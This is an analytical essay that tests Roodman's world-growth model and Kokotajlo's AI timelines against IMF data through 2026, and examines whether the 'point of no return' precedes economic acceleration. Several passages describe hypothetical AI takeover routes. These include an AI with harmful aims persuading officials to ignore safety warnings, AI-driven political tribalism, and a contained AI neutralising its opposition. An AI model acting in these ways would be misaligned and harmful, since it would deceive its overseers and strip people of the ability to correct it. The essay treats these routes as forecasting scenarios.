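Seven more years of data are now nearly complete. The table uses growth rates from the International Monetary Fund, which Roodman also used to extend his series after 2010. The figures through 2024 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and the last two come from its October forecast, as reported in Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).

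| Year | World growth |
|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% |
| 2021 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 3.5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% |

Together these put GWP in 2026 at roughly $90 trillion in 1990 dollars, about 23% above its 2019 level. On the smooth curve that explodes in 2047, it would be $124 trillion, or 68% above the 2019 level. Growth averaged 3.0% a year over this period, compared with 7.7% on the curve. The gap should now be widening, because the growth rate on a hyperbola is 1/(B × years left), which gives about 9% at the end of 2026.

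Growth since 2019 fits the model poorly, but with the parameters at their best-fit values, roughly one simulated path in six would have grown at least this slowly. The shortfall is stronger evidence against the model when combined with the low results of the preceding decades.

Roodman's solution also gives a new explosion date. With his parameters held fixed, the median wait in years is

wait = GWP^(−0.5516) / (23.45 × e^(−12.66))

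where GWP is in billions of 1990 dollars. For 2019 this gives 27.8 years, and for 2026 it gives 24.8. Seven years have passed and the wait has shortened by three, so the explosion has moved from 2047 to about 2051. Kokotajlo's three-year doublings would then begin in about 2041 instead of 2037. The pandemic explains little of the delay. If the world had grown by 3.4% in both 2020 and 2021, the date would be only about five months earlier.

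The formula also shows why the predicted date keeps moving later. At the current growth rate of 3.1% a year, each year of growth shortens the wait by only about five months, so the predicted date of the explosion moves about seven months later. For the date to stay at 2051, the world economy would have to grow by more than 7% a year from now on.

This changes only the model's starting point. Refitting the model with the new figures would also change its parameters, probably making the date later. Between the fits ending in 2000 and 2019, B fell from 0.595 to 0.552 and the projected explosion date moved 16 years later. At that pace, a fit ending in 2026 would give about 2053.

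Kokotajlo's early dates have held up worst. His 10% chance of TAI by 2027 came from the simulated paths that reach near-infinite output by 2037. On a smooth path to infinity in 2037, world output would be growing by about 18% a year at the end of 2026, and growth would have to jump to 26% for three-year doublings to start in 2027. The IMF instead expects economies to slow that year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). TAI by 2027 would therefore require the sudden switch Kokotajlo described, and Roodman's model doesn't estimate how likely that is.

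## Is faster economic growth the right sign of transformative AI?

Kokotajlo thought the date to plan around could fall years before or after TAI, so even a perfect forecast of world growth would not have satisfied him. A month after his post on Roodman's model, he developed the point in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he listed his own 2037 figure among the uses of GDP that need a note of caution.

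### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's October 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the date he had in mind, the point of no return, as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He had repeatedly explained the idea in conversations about careers. A plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is a poor one if AI takes over in ten. It may already be useless if the chance to change the outcome disappears in five years, long before any AI holds political power.

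In one of his examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, rivals will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might take years, but it would already be too late to prevent. In another, AI is strong at little besides persuasion, and its use has made politics so tribal that governments and AI companies won't take the risk seriously. He also imagines many weak AI systems spread through the economy, earning so much money that slowing them down is politically impossible. Growth might well be rising already in that case, so not all of his examples put the point of no return before faster growth.

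Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence gradually, and that the loss may have begun years ago. One critic thought the loss really was gradual and that a single date could only approximate it. The point of no return is a practical problem for forecasters, because no statistical office measures it and people might still disagree years afterwards about whether it had passed.

### Growth as an effect of AI

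In *Against GDP*, Kokotajlo thinks that if world growth accelerates sharply in the next twenty years or so, AI will be the cause, since space mining, fusion power and 3D printing are unlikely to do so in that time. The 2037 date depended on this premise, which also implies that growth will speed up only some time after AI systems gain the abilities that drive it. He compares forecasting AI from growth to forecasting the world's fossil fuel use by extending the trend in global temperature.

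A temperature record that ended in 1700 would contain almost no trace of coal burning, so nobody could use it to predict when industry would start burning coal on a large scale. Roodman's data have a similar limitation for predicting transformative AI, because they end in 2019, when AI had hardly affected world output.

AI would cause both the economic acceleration and the point of no return that Kokotajlo worries about, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Suppose the abilities needed to speed up the economy arrive in 2028 and take six years to affect GWP, while those needed to bring about a point of no return arrive in 2030 and take one year. The point of no return then comes in 2031 and the acceleration in 2034. If the economic delay is two years instead of six, the acceleration comes first, in 2030.

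Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together. They would have to show that the abilities arrive at about the same time and that the delays are similar. This is a good argument that growth is a noisy indicator, but it doesn't show which date comes first, and he accepts that growth might accelerate years before the point of no return.

When a commenter asked what counts as accelerating growth, Kokotajlo suggested 9% a year or more. Under Roodman's model, growth should be reaching that rate about now, but actual growth is about a third of that.

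### How power could shift first

Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on the cost of running AI. New abilities tend to appear first in AI systems that are very expensive to run. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do many people's jobs for less than their wages. But a single AI that guided a political faction might be worth a million dollars a day to its owners.

Delay could have the same effect. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, but companies need time to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that it takes less than three years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten.

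An AI with harmful aims might be able to gain time without first conquering anything. It could persuade the people in charge to ignore those who warn about it, for instance by supporting officials who already believe that a defective safety method worked. Kokotajlo thought this could be much easier than transforming the world economy. Governments could also choose to keep growth low. In a cold war, each superpower might keep its best AI off the market.

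The copy of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website includes the objection that growth should accelerate somewhat before AI causes a point of no return, because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause one. Kokotajlo replied in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth accelerates only when AI takes over an unusually large share of human tasks. If that share is 30%, he thought, the automated tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. The 30% figure is an illustration, and the reply is a guess about the order in which AI will learn different tasks.

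Paul Christiano expects growth to accelerate first. He told Kokotajlo that AI products will take much less time to develop than past products did. Companies could then deploy one generation of AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before developers had a substantially better one. They disagree largely about whether businesses can put a new system to use faster than developers can replace it.

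Kokotajlo described this conversation in a later review of his essay for the forum LessWrong. He found some of Christiano's points helpful but stood by the essay and said he referred to it constantly. He also wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerates, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where that happens.

### European conquest before industrial growth

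As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo pointed to European expansion. He thought it had become fairly clear by 1700 that Europeans would dominate the world, and that other peoples could do much less to prevent it than in 1000 or 1500. European powers by then ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet on Roodman's chart, GWP in 1700 still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and by Kokotajlo's reading growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

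He warned against relying heavily on this analogy. It has no obvious counterpart to an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and other historical cases might fit better. He also wondered whether computers and the internet correspond to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine, in which case the equivalent of the conquests may be happening already.

A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in individual countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even 0.14% was fast by historical standards. At that rate, the world's population would have multiplied by about 4,000 between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, but the usual rough estimates put the increase closer to 50-fold. World figures for the later period, which are much less certain than Britain's, show growth of 0.09% a year between 1000 and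 1500 and 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. An acceleration of this size is hard to see on a chart that covers twelve thousand years.

Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than gross world product, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument applied to that measure too. He had chosen 1700 because the acceleration first became clear then, and he argued that the point of no return had already passed by that time. A commenter offered a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and an observer recognises a new era only at the end of the second doubling. By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo thought the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had believed for a large gap between the point of no return and the acceleration in growth.

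The precedent is therefore better evidence that observers can recognise an acceleration too late than that power shifts before growth changes at all. World growth figures would lengthen the delay, because they average the leading countries with all the others.

### What growth has in its favour

Growth is concrete and statistical offices measure it, so two people who disagree about AI can agree in advance on a growth rate that would show who was right. Kokotajlo replied that a vague measure of the right thing is better than a precise measure of the wrong one. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a career, but it is less helpful to a forecaster, who needs a way to tell whether a prediction failed. As a compromise, he proposed using the market value of the leading AI companies, which he considered a significantly better proxy than GWP, though still imperfect.

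Kokotajlo also criticized the use of growth to measure how suddenly AI will transform the world. Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which GWP completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. The smooth curve that explodes in 2047 easily meets this condition, since its four-year doubling runs from 2034 to 2038 and its first one-year doubling starts in late 2043. Any smooth hyperbola with a scale effect B below 2 also meets it, and Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55. Anyone who extrapolates growth in this way has therefore assumed a slow takeoff before considering how AI might develop.

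Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return has features such as smaller failures that people can learn from, widespread concern about AI, varied systems, progress spread across many projects, and a general sense that the world has become strange. He gave an example in which the two definitions conflict. A government takes over the country's main computing centres to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run. The AI soon neutralises its opposition, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. GWP then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test even though the decisive event was sudden.

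### Capability and growth in 2026

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, added that a new technology can even lower output at first. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who say that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring before they raise output. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point. Barnett's point strengthens the case for a long economic delay, but it isn't evidence about how soon a point of no return might come.

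AI's abilities have outpaced economic growth in 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI in October, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its coding assistant in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with about $120,000 of AI use, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

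The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that American output per hour had grown only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These are effects of spending on AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

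Some of the gap may come from how statisticians measure output. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP. National accounts generally value software that a company writes for its own use by what it cost to produce, so a much cheaper rewrite can appear as less investment. But productivity growth may also be slow because AI is still poor at many of the tasks that make up most jobs. Productivity figures can't distinguish this from a delay in adoption. They also don't show that a point of no return has come, or that it will come before growth accelerates.

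The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. He reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. A takeover that soon would happen before world output had time to double over four years.

### What Kokotajlo forecasts from now

Kokotajlo's recent forecasts do not use GWP. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based the scenario in *AI 2027* on trends in AI, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that stage the project relied on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. It later added estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. It also added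 the leading AI company's revenue, which is the closest of these measures to economic data.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Its main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else, because developers may struggle to collect data in other fields. This resembles Kokotajlo's objection to GWP, since in both cases progress in one kind of ability may be a poor guide to progress in another.
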